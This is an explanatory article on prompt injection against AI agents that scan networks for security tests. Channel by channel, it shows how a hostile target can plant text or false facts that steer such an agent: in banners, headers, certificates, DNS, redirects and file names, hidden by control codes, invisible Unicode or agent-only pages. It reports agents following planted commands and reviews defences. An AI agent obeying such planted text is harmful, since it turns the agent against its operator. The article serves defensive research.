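# Prompt injection from scanned targets into AI reconnaissance agents

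## What is a recon agent, and what is prompt injection?

A recon agent is a language model that runs security tools against a network or a website, reads the results and picks the next tool to run. "Recon" is short for reconnaissance, the information-gathering stage of a security test or an attack. Much of the text in the results comes from the machines under examination, so if the party under test is hostile, it can plant text meant to change what the agent does next. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, call it a fatal flaw that AI security agents process untrusted replies from the same systems they set out to attack.

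Human testers read such text too, but a person who finds a command addressed to "the scanner" on a web page will usually see that it did not come from the client. Language models are less reliable at distinguishing the client's instructions from text found on the target. Security researchers call the attack that exploits this weakness prompt injection.

### An ordinary reconnaissance sequence

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, and its first stage is reconnaissance. *APT-Agent* (2026), which describes an automated testing system, defines reconnaissance as collecting information about hosts, services and software versions to map the attack surface, the places where an attacker could try to get in. Suppose a company hires someone to test one web server and gives them only the server's address.

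The tester starts with a port scan. A port is a numbered channel on which a machine can accept connections. A program such as Nmap tries many ports and lists the open ones, which in this case are one for remote login and two for web traffic. Next the tester connects to the remote-login port and waits for the banner, a line of text that a network service sends when a client connects. The banner often contains the software's name and version, which the tester can look up in public databases of known vulnerabilities.

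On the web ports, the tester first requests the HTTP headers, the short labelled lines that a web server sends before each page. They often name the server software, and they include any cookies and, if the page has moved, its new address. The encrypted web port also sends a certificate, the file a browser uses to check that it has reached the right site. It lists the domain names it covers, its issuer and its expiry date. One certificate can cover several names, and if one of them belongs to a forgotten test site, the tester has a new place to look.

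The tester then runs a directory brute-forcing tool, which requests many guessed paths from the web server to find which exist. The tool returns a status code and usually a response size for each guess. Most guesses fail, but the few that succeed may lead to a login page, a backup folder or an administration panel, which the tester opens and reads.

The tester uses each result to decide where to look next, and automated systems work the same way. In *PenForge* (2026), a planning model first runs a content-discovery tool against a web application and uses the findings to rank the types of attack worth trying. The system then builds a specialist agent for each attempt in turn until one succeeds.

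### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns some of that text into action. In the setup that *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes, the model receives a task, a specification of the available tools and the results of earlier actions. It answers either in ordinary language or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness may check, change or block the request. If it allows the request, it runs the tool and passes the tool output, the text the tool returns, back to the model. Instructions, earlier steps and tool output together form the context, which is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step.

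The set of tools can be small. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark of how penetration-testing agents behave when a target supplies deceptive evidence, gives its agent a command shell and four tools for reading, writing and searching files. A shell is enough for reconnaissance because the model can use it to run any scanner installed on the machine.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, divide the loop of an attacking agent into three steps. The agent assesses the situation and plans an action. It carries the action out, for instance by running a port scan. Then it analyses the response and adjusts its plan. The loop ends when the agent reaches its objective or uses up its allowance of time or attempts. In simple notation:

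aₜ₊₁ = M(g, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ, oₜ)

M is the model, g is the goal, each a is an action and each o is the tool output that followed it. Everything inside the brackets is context. For a recon agent, a typical output splits further:

oₜ = sₜ + rₜ

Here, s is text that comes from the tool itself, such as the column headings of a port-scan report, and r is text copied from the target's reply. In the example above, a₁ is the port scan, a₂ is the connection to the remote-login port and r₂ is the banner. The model chooses a₃ with the banner in its context, so the target has supplied one of the inputs to that choice without needing access to the model, the harness or the goal.

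Pasquini and colleagues express the same point as a formula in which an agent's action depends on its objective and the state of its environment. They represent a hostile target by keeping the objective fixed and replacing the environment with a version the defender has altered.

A harness can label parts of the context as instructions or data, but the model takes them all in as one input, as Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning point out. The formula shows the goal, g, as a separate term, but this doesn't guarantee that g will influence the model more than r.

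Designs differ in who sees the target's reply and who approves the next action. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) surveys about twenty systems. In ARACNE, a single model writes terminal commands, reads the output and refines the next command. In PentestGPT, a person validates actions before they run. PTFusion assigns reconnaissance to separate agents under a master agent. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) notes that other systems have no separate reconnaissance agent and use their general planning or execution modules for it. "Recon agent" therefore names a role, and the model that fills it may go on to exploit what it found.

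### How an agent differs from a conventional scanner

Security teams ran automated scanners for decades before language models. *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, a guide from the web-testing software maker PortSwigger, distinguishes AI-powered scanners from conventional ones by how they make decisions. A conventional scanner follows fixed logic and compares responses with patterns and signatures of known vulnerabilities. An AI-powered scanner interprets the text of a response, infers the application's state and uses that to build its next request.

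When a banner contains a version number followed by an English sentence, a conventional scanner checks the version number against a list and reports any match. The sentence matches no signature, so the scanner stores or drops it, and its next request is unaffected. A hostile target cannot give such a scanner a new task in plain English, though it can still fool the scanner with a false version number, or crash it with a malformed reply if the scanner's code has a bug.

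An agent also reads the sentence, and its operator wants it to. If a comment in a page's source mentions that an old copy of the site still runs on another port, a good tester would follow that lead, but a signature-based scanner would miss it. PortSwigger says AI-powered scanners find complex business logic that conventional ones ignore, and T Y and Nath say language models can work out the security implications of service banners, system logs and source code. Reading free text also exposes the agent to prompt injection, but without that ability it would be close to a conventional scanner.

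In practice, agents run conventional scanners and read their reports. A sentence in an Nmap report that was harmless when only people and parsers handled it becomes input to a decision once a model reads it.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the model's input, for example as a message to a chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in material that the model will read while it works, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output. The attacker and the user are then different people, and the user may never see the planted text, known as the payload.

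Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues argued that once an application fetches outside material for its model, the distinction between data and instructions blurs, and anyone who can write to that material can try to steer the model remotely. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion engines and test applications of their own.

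Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning compare prompt injection with cross-site scripting, a long-standing web attack in which text that an attacker inserts into a page runs as a program in a visitor's browser. In both attacks, a system takes in text as data but treats it as instructions.

Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves the payload where the model may retrieve it, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it, for example by email. Reconnaissance is closer to passive delivery, but two differences favour the attacker. A search assistant comes across a poisoned page by chance among many harmless ones, whereas an operator points a recon agent at a particular target and wants it to examine everything there. A live server can also give different clients different answers, because it composes each reply after the request arrives.

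The payload does not have to be in the first reply. In the demonstration by Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, the agent first requested only the HTTP headers and received the ordinary headers of a simple Python web server. It judged the service legitimate and fetched the full page, which contained the payload.

A hostile target can also plant false facts that contain no instructions. For example, a banner with the wrong version number, or a page that makes a harmless flaw look exploitable, can redirect an agent. This is ordinary deception and falls outside the definition of prompt injection, though it reaches the agent by the same route and enters the same formula through r. T Y and Nath list "observation poisoning" alongside prompt injection among the attacks on single-agent systems. The difference matters for defence because a filter that looks for commands won't catch a false version number.

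### The parties

The agent acts for its operator, the person or organisation that starts it, sets its goal, and owns the machine and credentials it uses. A hostile target is a scanned system where the person or organisation running it, or a user who can write to it, tries to influence the agent. "Hostile" describes the target's relation to the agent and doesn't imply wrongdoing. For example, Pasquini and colleagues model the attacking agent and the defender of the scanned machine as two players in a game, where the defender plants the payload to protect the machine from an intruder.

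A site can deliver a payload even if its owner is honest, because third parties can add content to it. PortSwigger gives the examples of blog comments and product reviews. An outsider writes instructions in a comment, the site stores it, and the scanner reads it while crawling. The site's owner may be the client who ordered the test. The outsider controls far less of the scan result than a server's owner does, but may gain more from it, since scanners often run inside internal networks and hold logged-in sessions that outsiders lack. PortSwigger likens the attack to cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a more privileged party into doing something the attacker cannot do directly.

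Security teams, bug hunters and intruders were all running such agents by 2026. PortSwigger says application security teams commonly use AI-powered scanners. T Y and Nath attribute the demand to a persistent shortage of skilled testers and to systems too large to test by hand.

Bug hunters look for flaws in companies' systems for rewards, often through platforms such as HackerOne. In its annual report for 2025, HackerOne (2025) counted more than 560 valid reports from fully autonomous agents, which it calls hackbots. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* reports that hackbots made more than 1,100 submissions in the reporting period, nearly half of them valid.

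Figures for AI use in general are much higher, but they include people who only ask a chatbot for help. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (Wordfence, 2026) covers reports of flaws in WordPress software, which Wordfence pays for. The share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI in some form rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% by spring. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), the chief executive, Kara Sprague, says that 85% of researchers in HackerOne's 2026 survey reported actively building their AI skills.

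Most of the evidence on intruders dates from the autumn of 2026. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described recent intrusions in which attackers used agentic penetration-testing frameworks. In November, Google reported an attack by Russian-speaking hackers that its analysts believe is the first cyberattack AI ran from end to end. The targets appear to have included French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, adds that Google had seen the open-source frameworks CAIRN and PentAGI used against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia.

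A week later, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reported further campaigns in which attackers' autonomous agents used standard tools. An intruder's agent that runs a standard port scanner reads the same kind of banner as a hired tester's agent, so the owner of the scanned machine can put text in the banner for either agent to read.

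## Which parts of a scan result can a hostile target write?

In the formula oₜ = sₜ + rₜ, r is the text that a tool copies from the target's reply. Two things limit it. The protocol limits what the target can send, and the tool may keep only part of what arrives:

rₜ = f(xₜ)

The target controls its whole reply, but the tool's developers decided how the tool processes that reply before printing a result. They mostly made those decisions before language models read scan reports. Netcat, which connects to a port and prints what comes back, removes nothing. A port scan that lists only open and closed ports removes almost everything, though the target still decides which ports seem open.

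### Service banners

A server's operator can write its banner, though most keep the software's default. For SSH, the usual protocol for remote login, the standards body IETF requires an identification string with a protocol version, a software version and an optional comment. An early IETF draft caps the string at 255 characters, including the line ending, as does the final standard. That leaves room for about forty English words. The draft also lets the server send other lines first, as long as none of them starts with "SSH-", so the cap applies only to the identification string.

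Other protocols have their own limits, and client software adds more. Pasquini and colleagues keep their payloads short partly because some File Transfer Protocol (FTP) clients expect short strings from the server.

Nmap's version detection compares a target's reply with a library of patterns and prints a product name and version. It copies the version, and sometimes a comment, directly from the reply, but drops most other text. If no pattern matches, Nmap prints an encoded copy of the reply with a request to submit it to the project. An agent can also run an Nmap script that prints the banner, cut to one line by default.

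Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) tested banners directly in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. They planted payloads in 17 kinds of text that testing agents commonly read, and gave the agents each tool's complete output. The 17 included text from an open port, read with Netcat, and an SSH banner, which the agent received by starting an ordinary login. SSH clients don't normally show the identification string at login, so the payload was probably in the separate message that a server can display during login. Where a payload was planted made little difference to whether it worked.

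### HTTP headers

A web server's operator controls its headers, although the application behind the server and any proxy in front of it can add their own. Each header is a name followed by a value, and a server can use names that no standard defines. In a mailing-list exchange, Newton (2025) quoted an HTTP standard that mostly sets minimum sizes and leaves the maximums to implementers, and the HTTP specialist Mark Nottingham explained that software and individual deployments impose arbitrary limits on line length, value length, the number of lines and total header size. A value has to stay on one line, and software handles plain ASCII most reliably, but an English sentence can satisfy both restrictions.

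By default, the download tool curl prints a page without its headers. When the user asks for the headers, curl prints all of them, including non-standard ones. A conventional scanner that checks headers for known problems usually reports only the headers it is programmed to check.

Website operators already plant instructions in HTTP headers. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions and added results from Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They found 15,387 instances, 7,887 of them in HTTP headers. All the header instances used non-standard header names, and about 96% used either X-AI or X-LLM. The researchers checked the other candidates by hand but accepted every header match as genuine because they reasoned that such phrases have no ordinary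 use in headers.

A standard header can also carry a payload. Pasquini and colleagues built Mantis, a system that protects a machine by luring hostile AI agents to decoys. On one decoy website, the Server header gives the name and version of a common web server, followed by a short claim that the site has an SQL injection flaw, which would let an attacker alter the site's database queries. Control codes hide the claim from a person viewing the header in a terminal, but an agent still receives it. Mantis uses the claim to make the agent try the decoy before the machine's real services.

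The header contains a false statement in a field where testers expect a product name, and it contains no instruction. Pasquini and colleagues accept that such a message may not fit the definition of prompt injection, because they don't intend the agent to execute it.

### TLS certificate fields

A server using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, sends a certificate whose subject describes the holder. Sun, Debnath and colleagues describe such names in *On the Unnecessary Complexity of Names in X.509* as composite records with optional fields, including a common name, an organisation, a town and a state or province. The internet standard for certificates allows up to 64 characters each for the common name and organisation, and up to 128 each for the town and state. A separate list holds the domain names the certificate covers.

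Anyone can create a self-signed certificate, and nobody else checks its contents. nbailey.ca's *The Cursed Certificate* describes one that a website owner made in 2021 to annoy people who run scanners. The state field held an antivirus test string, the town field held a spam-filter test string, and the organisation field held a fragment of HTML. Another field imitated the output of a command run by an administrator. The common name used decorative Unicode letters. When the owner inspected the certificate with the command-line program openssl, it printed the ordinary characters in full and the decorative ones as byte codes.

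The owner configured the server to present this certificate only to visitors who connected by IP address. Visitors who used the site's name received a trusted certificate. Scanners often work through IP addresses, so the owner could show them the certificate without disturbing ordinary readers.

Odd certificates are common enough that an agent might not treat another one as suspicious. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), a survey of language-model services exposed to the internet, counted more than 210,000 whose certificates had "localhost" or no readable value as the common name.

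One field can also imitate another. An older paper from the security company IOActive describes an organisation name that contains the label and value of a common name. When software prints the certificate's subject on a single line, that line appears to include a common name that the certificate does not have. A program can tell the fields apart by reading the certificate's internal structure, but a model that reads only the printed line has much less information to distinguish them.

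A target has less control over the text in a publicly trusted certificate. A certificate authority, the company or charity that issues the certificate, checks that the applicant controls each domain name. The most common type leaves out the organisation's name, and for other types the authority verifies the legal name. An applicant therefore can't put an arbitrary sentence in the domain name or organisation fields.

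A hostile target that controls a domain can still put text in the names beneath it, using up to 63 characters between dots and 253 in total. Letters, digits and hyphens are enough to spell out a phrase or a name that suggests a forgotten administration panel. One certificate can list dozens of these names.

Tools treat certificate fields differently. By default, Nmap's certificate script prints the domain list and four fields of the subject, including the organisation and the state. The security company cirosec describes SNItch, a reconnaissance tool that takes only hostnames from certificates and feeds them back into its scan. SNItch would ignore a sentence planted in the organisation field, but it could scan a planted hostname next. It also searches the public logs where certificate authorities record the certificates they issue, so a planted name can reach the tester before any connection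 to the target.

No published experiment appears to have put a payload in a certificate field and measured how an agent responded. The risk is inferred from the fact that the target can write the field's text, common tools print it, and the model reads their output.

### DNS records

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into numeric addresses and stores other information about a domain. Whoever controls a domain writes its records. The holder of a numeric address controls its reverse record, which translates the address back into a name. The holder is usually a hosting company that lets customers choose the name.

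Hostnames in DNS have the same length limits as those in certificates. Nmap prints the hostname from a reverse DNS lookup at the top of its report on each machine. Text records, which site owners mostly use to set email policies and prove domain ownership, can hold far more text. Each record can contain many strings of up to 255 bytes, with no restriction on which bytes they use. Lookup tools such as dig print these strings in quotation marks and convert unusual bytes to numeric codes, but leave English sentences intact. Tools that only look for subdomains discard text records.

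None of the 17 locations that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested was a DNS record, so this channel too is an inference from the mechanism.

An agent can read DNS records without contacting the scanned machine, because other servers supply them. It can also read stored banners, headers and certificates this way, through Shodan and Censys. Khodayari and colleagues found 3,312 of their planted instructions through those two services. An agent that searches such a service may read text that the target wrote weeks earlier, even if the operator has told it not to contact the target yet.

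### Redirect addresses

A redirect sends the client to another address, which the server supplies in a header. The operator writes the whole address, including the domain, path and any parameters, within the size limits for headers. The address can't contain spaces, but words separated by hyphens are still legible.

By default, curl neither follows a redirect nor prints its destination. Nmap's page-title script follows some redirects, and when it doesn't follow one to a different site, it prints the destination address. The target's text then appears in the report even though the scanner never visited that address.

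For an agent, a redirect's destination usually matters more than its wording. The owner of the odd certificate at nbailey.ca set the server to redirect each scanner to the scanner's own address. PortSwigger warns that a redirect can send an AI-powered scanner to an unintended destination on the internal network where it runs.

An operator can't solve this by forbidding redirects. In the conference talk *Oh Hai AI! Pwning AI Pentesters*, Vervier (2026) points out that an agent testing pages behind a login has to follow redirects to whatever outside service handles sign-in. If someone plants a reference to a fake sign-in service in a support ticket or user profile, the agent has no reliable way to tell that it's fake. A list of approved services would block the custom and internal ones that many companies use. Vervier demonstrated the attack working but gave no success rate. The planted reference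 was in user-written content, so the demonstration doesn't show how a model reacts to words inside a redirect address.

### Page titles, error pages and page bodies

The site's operator writes the page title, and on sites with user profiles or listings a user may write part of it. HTML sets no maximum length for titles. Nmap's title script truncates those longer than 65 characters, which still leaves room for a short sentence. Site owners seem to rarely plant instructions in titles, as Khodayari and colleagues found only eight.

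A target can write in two parts of an error response, the phrase after the status code and the page itself. In HTTP/1.1, a short phrase such as "Not Found" follows the status code, and the server can replace it with other text. HTTP/2 dropped this phrase. The page can be as long as any other. Some error pages repeat the address the client requested, so an outsider can write part of the page by getting the agent to follow a prepared link.

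Directory brute-forcing tools normally hide "not found" replies, so those pages don't reach the model. But an agent investigating why its own request failed will read the error in full. Mantis exploits this with a decoy login page that shows a database error by default, to suggest that the site passes user input to its database unchecked.

The page body can hold the most text. Under the IETF's *RFC 9112*, which defines HTTP/1.1, a client reads the body until it reaches the stated length or the connection closes. The standard sets no maximum length, and the body can use any character set. The body also includes material that a browser doesn't display, such as comments, scripts and structured data for search engines. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,996 planted instructions in structured data and 675 in comments. Of all the instructions they found, 284 were in site-wide files such as sitemaps.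 Testers often fetch these files early because the files list a site's pages.

In practice, the harness limits how much of the response body reaches the model more than the protocol does. Some harnesses pass on the raw HTML, while others convert it to plain text or cut it to fit the context. To test the effect of format, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct planted prompts from real pages and gave each to 13 models in four formats, asking for a summary of the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a snapshot of the rendered page and 0.2% with the raw response, including headers.

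Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to clues lost when HTML is converted to plain text. In HTML, a model can see that a sentence is in a comment or an invisible element. Conversion can remove the comment, but it keeps text that styling had hidden and makes it look like any other sentence. Errors may account for part of the low figure for raw responses, because 25.8% of those runs failed when the input was too long for the model. The models also had no tools and no security task, so these percentages don't predict how often a recon agent would comply.

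Researchers have tested page bodies more than any other channel. Four of the 17 locations in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* were web pages, and Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning also put their payload in a page body.

### Paths, listings and links

In directory brute-forcing, the scanner tries names from a word list on the tester's machine. A name such as "backup" in the report therefore comes from that list, and the target controls only whether it appears.

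When a brute-forcing tool guesses from a list of N names, the target can produce any of 2ᴺ sets of results, but it can't add a word that is not on the list, and it has little control over the order. Writing a sentence this way is impractical, but planting false facts is easy. For example, a server can answer "found" for a backup folder and an administration panel that don't exist. Many brute-forcing tools first request random names to see how the server responds to requests for pages that can't exist, then filter out similar replies. This check can detect a server that accepts every guess in the same way, but not one that accepts only a few likely names and varies its replies.

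The target also writes the status code, the size of the reply and any redirect address. The first two are numbers, so only the redirect address can contain words. The agent will probably also open the page behind each result, which the target writes in full. Pasquini and colleagues suggest placing a decoy login page at an easily guessed name, such as one from the default list of the brute-forcing tool ffuf, so that the tester's own list leads the agent to it.

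A target can freely choose the names that appear in listings and links. When an agent lists the files on a server, the server supplies every name. Most file systems limit names to 255 bytes, but a fake server can ignore that limit. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that a payload of several sentences worked as a file name. Three of their 17 payload locations were file names, which the agents saw through FTP, the Windows file-sharing protocol and an Nmap report.

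Mantis also uses listings. Its fake file server generates folders whose names suggest credentials and database backups, and it can return thousands at once to fill the model's context. A hostile target also controls the address and visible text of each link on its pages. Some brute-forcing tools collect links from the pages they find and add them to the scan, so their reports mix names from the tester's list with names from the target.

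The 17 locations did not include a list of guessed paths, so the claim that the pattern of hits in such a list could mislead an agent is an inference from the mechanism.

### Text that people do not see

An operator looking at the same page or terminal session as the agent may see nothing wrong, because the browser or terminal interprets the incoming characters and displays the result. The harness usually gives the model the raw characters.

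Browsers don't display headers, comments or metadata. About 70% of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in places like these. Page authors can also hide ordinary text with styling, by matching its colour to the background, shrinking it or covering it with another element. When the researchers revisited 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements, they could see only 236 on the screen. Styling hid 2,703, and most of the others were no longer there. The *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), a trial on a personal website, used white text one pixel high.

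Terminals interpret short character sequences called control codes, which can change colours, move the cursor or conceal the text that follows. Mantis puts the concealing code before its payloads, and Pasquini and colleagues report that the code didn't seem to affect how agents behaved. In web pages they also wrap the payload in an HTML comment, so that it is hidden from people using a browser as well as people using curl in a terminal. Whether a control code hides the text depends on the tool. Nmap, for example, converts control characters in its scripts' output to visible codes, so a person reading that output would see the text.

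Unicode includes characters that people and models read differently. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe using invisible letters to add an ending to a web address that only the model reads. Other characters change what people see without changing what the model reads. In a test, the researchers inserted between one and 20 such characters into a password, which a person copied from a text editor and four models reproduced. With some characters, every model's copy differed from the person's. The same method can make a model miss a version number that a person sees.

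A server can also send people and agents different pages. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes a site that identifies visiting agents by their technical characteristics and sends them malicious content that neither human visitors nor standard security crawlers receive. A person who opens the address to check the agent's work gets the harmless version. Khodayari and colleagues note that their survey would miss such pages, so their count excludes payloads hidden this way.

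### Capacity and published tests

| Channel | What the target can write | Published experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Service banners | 255 characters in the SSH identification string, plus earlier lines; other protocols vary | Yes: Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested open-port text and an SSH banner |
| HTTP headers | Free text on one line; software sets the maximum | Yes: Khodayari and colleagues tested raw responses that included headers; Mantis uses the Server header as a lure |
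| Self-signed certificates | Any text, nominally 64 to 128 characters in the main name fields | None known; inferred from the mechanism |
| Publicly trusted certificates | Domain names of up to 253 characters; the issuer verifies any organisation name | None known; inferred from the mechanism |
| DNS records | Names of up to 253 characters; text records with many 255-byte strings | None known; inferred from the mechanism |
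| Redirect addresses | Any valid address, within header limits | In part: Vervier demonstrated a fake sign-in service, but not a payload in the address itself |
| Page titles | No fixed maximum; Nmap cuts titles longer than 65 characters | None known for titles alone; inferred from the mechanism |
| Error pages | A short phrase after the status code in HTTP/1.1, and a full page | In part: Mantis uses a fake database error as a lure |
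| Page bodies | No maximum in the protocol; the harness and context limit what the model reads | Yes: Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, Khodayari and colleagues, and Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning |
| Guessed paths | Which of the scanner's names seem to exist, with a status code, size and redirect for each | None known; inferred from the mechanism |
| File listings | Free choice of names, usually up to 255 bytes each | Yes: Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, and Pasquini and colleagues |

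## Why would a model act on text found in a scan?

A model processes a scan result the same way it processes its instructions. The harness passes the whole context as one text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it has written an answer or a tool call. A hostile target's banner is part of that sequence, so it can affect every prediction that follows.

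### Role labels are learned conventions

Harnesses put role tags around each part of the text a model reads to mark whether it came from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should use tool output as information but never follow it as instructions. Models learn this ranking from examples during training, but nothing inside a running model forces it to ignore a command between tool tags.

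Web developers prevent SQL injection by sending the database the query and the user's input separately, so the database can't run the input as a command. A language model, by contrast, processes both instructions and data as tokens from which to predict the next one. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Because of this difference, he thinks it very possible that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection.

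The tags are tokens too, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out that an attacker can imitate them. A harness can strip exact copies of its own tags from tool output, but this won't remove a sentence that sounds like a user's request and contains no tags.

Ye and colleagues measured how much that resemblance matters. They wrapped the same passages of web text in different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Only the tags differed, so the probe could learn only their effect. They then put messages that people had written to chatbots inside tool tags. In four open models, the probe gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the messages were user text, and never more than 20% that they were tool output. If the models had kept track of the tags, the probe would have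 classed the messages as tool output.

In another test, an agent summarised web pages containing a planted command to send out a private file. The researchers kept the command the same across 1,000 attempts but varied the text around it. The agent sent the file in 2% of the attempts where the probe rated the command least like user text, and in 70% of those where it rated the command most like user text. The four probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

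### The attention argument

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning trace the problem to attention, the calculation that determines how much each token in the context affects the model's processing of another:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The model represents each token as a list of numbers and computes three more lists from it. The query describes what information is relevant to the current token, the key describes what a token offers for matching, and the value holds the information it passes on. The tables Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all the tokens. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ, the table K turned on its side, gives a score for each pair of tokens. Dividing the scores by the square root of dₖ, the length of each key, keeps them from growing too large. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which the model uses to mix the values.

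The standard attention formula has no term for a token's source, as Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) observe in *Origin Is All You Need*. The client's instructions and the target's banner therefore enter K and V in the same way. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning conclude that untrusted tokens can influence the output just as strongly as trusted ones, and they call this a core limitation of the architecture.

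The premise is correct, but it doesn't show that training can't teach a model to discount untrusted text. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split the result of attention into two sums, which in simplified form are:

output = Σ αⱼvⱼ (trusted tokens) + Σ αⱼvⱼ (untrusted tokens)

Each v is a token's value and each α is its weight. The attention formula makes the weights of untrusted tokens positive, but their size depends on Q and K, which the model computes with parameters set in training. After the first layer, a token's representation also carries information from the tokens before it, including role tags. Training can therefore teach a model to give a command in tool output little weight, or to read it without acting on it. But an agent must give the scan result some weight to use the port numbers in it.

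Experiments support this reading. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares defences on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. One defence, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer the user's instruction to a planted one, without changing the attention formula. It cut the attack success rate from 23.1% to 2.1% on a benchmark of fixed attacks, but on another benchmark, an attacking model trained against SecAlign succeeded 82% of the time. The model had learned to discount planted instructions, but a persistent attacker could still get past this training.

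Shilov and colleagues' own method adds the missing term to the formula. For each pair of tokens the score becomes:

score = q·k / √dₖ + log σ(g)

Here q and k are one token's query and another's key. The gate g is a number learned in training that depends on whether each token is trusted, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Adding log σ(g) to the score multiplies the token's weight by σ(g) before softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1. Models already hide later tokens from earlier ones in the same way, by adding minus infinity to the score. Training added only 46,080 numbers to a model with 70 billion parameters, and the strongest attacking model then succeeded 1% of the time. The missing term therefore matters, but developers can add one to an existing model. In tests on a smaller model, attackers with full access to its internals still reached a 50% success rate, though they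 needed about three times as much computation as they did without the gates.

Pant and colleagues offer a more careful version of the architectural argument. They ask how well anyone could tell from a token's internal representation whether it came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is:

P = ½(1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best classifier would be wrong 1% of the time, and an attacker could look for those cases. The sets overlap at the model's input, where a word has the same representation whoever wrote it. For the later layers, where a word's representation also depends on context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it.

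From this and two further steps, they conclude that a model can't guarantee perfect protection if it processes instructions and data together without enforced separation. They add that some defences still work better than others. Their conclusion doesn't apply to systems that block untrusted text from the relevant calculations or have a program outside the model approve tool calls.

### A label that failed

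A harness can also label tool output in ordinary words. In the demonstration by Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, the harness wrapped each server reply in a marker with an instruction to treat the reply as data. The agent still accepted the planted instruction and was preparing to run the command when the researchers stopped it.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning believe the marker backfired because the model took it as a sign that the content was trustworthy. They report no comparison of runs with and without the marker, so the demonstration shows that it failed to protect the agent, but not that it made the agent more likely to follow injected instructions. Their improved defence, which blocked every attack they tried, combines a similar marker with several filters, and they don't report the marker's separate effect. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking the data made injection harder.

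Labeling a token with its origin doesn't teach the model how far to trust it, as Zhang and colleagues note. They therefore train their model first on what the labels mean and then on resisting injection. *LTBD* (2026) keeps the model fixed and trains only four special markers, which go around the instructions and the data. *ASIDE* (2025) uses no markers. It applies a fixed rotation to the representation of every data token, so the same word is represented differently as data than as an instruction. A target can't undo the rotation by writing a false marker. But when Shilov and colleagues applied this method to the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the model largely lost its ability to call tools.

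### Why a planted clue looks like progress

A recon agent's operator has told it to look for signs of weakness and follow them up, and real evidence of a flaw often includes commands, error messages and encoded text. This gives the agent a reason to run a command it finds in a scan, which an assistant that summarises web pages mostly lacks.

The payload in Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning's demonstration was disguised as a notice about a security flaw. The agent reported that it had found a vulnerability, decoded the hidden command to see what it did, and took the result as confirmation. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning suggest, without having tested it, that models learn this pattern from security documentation, where the discovery of a flaw often leads to a command that exploits it.

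Training a model to put its user's instructions above tool output helps most when the two conflict. Here they seemed to agree, because the user wanted the agent to exploit any flaw it found and the payload offered a way to do it.

Pasquini and colleagues used this when they built Mantis. They found that text matching the agent's goal worked better than a blunt order to ignore all previous instructions. Their payloads tell the agent that it has almost broken into the target and present the defender's command as the last step. The agents were also easier to steer after making some progress, so Mantis waits until an agent has exploited a decoy before it sends the payload. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the effect to momentum. Model developers' defences may also contribute, since the blunt order is a well-known attack phrase that models and filters can learn to recognise.

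Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found something similar when they planted the same messages with and without the wording of a typical prompt injection. The wording helped in a few cases, such as when the aim was to persuade an agent that a machine had no flaws, but it generally made the messages less effective. Often the model or the service running it detected the attempted manipulation and refused to continue.

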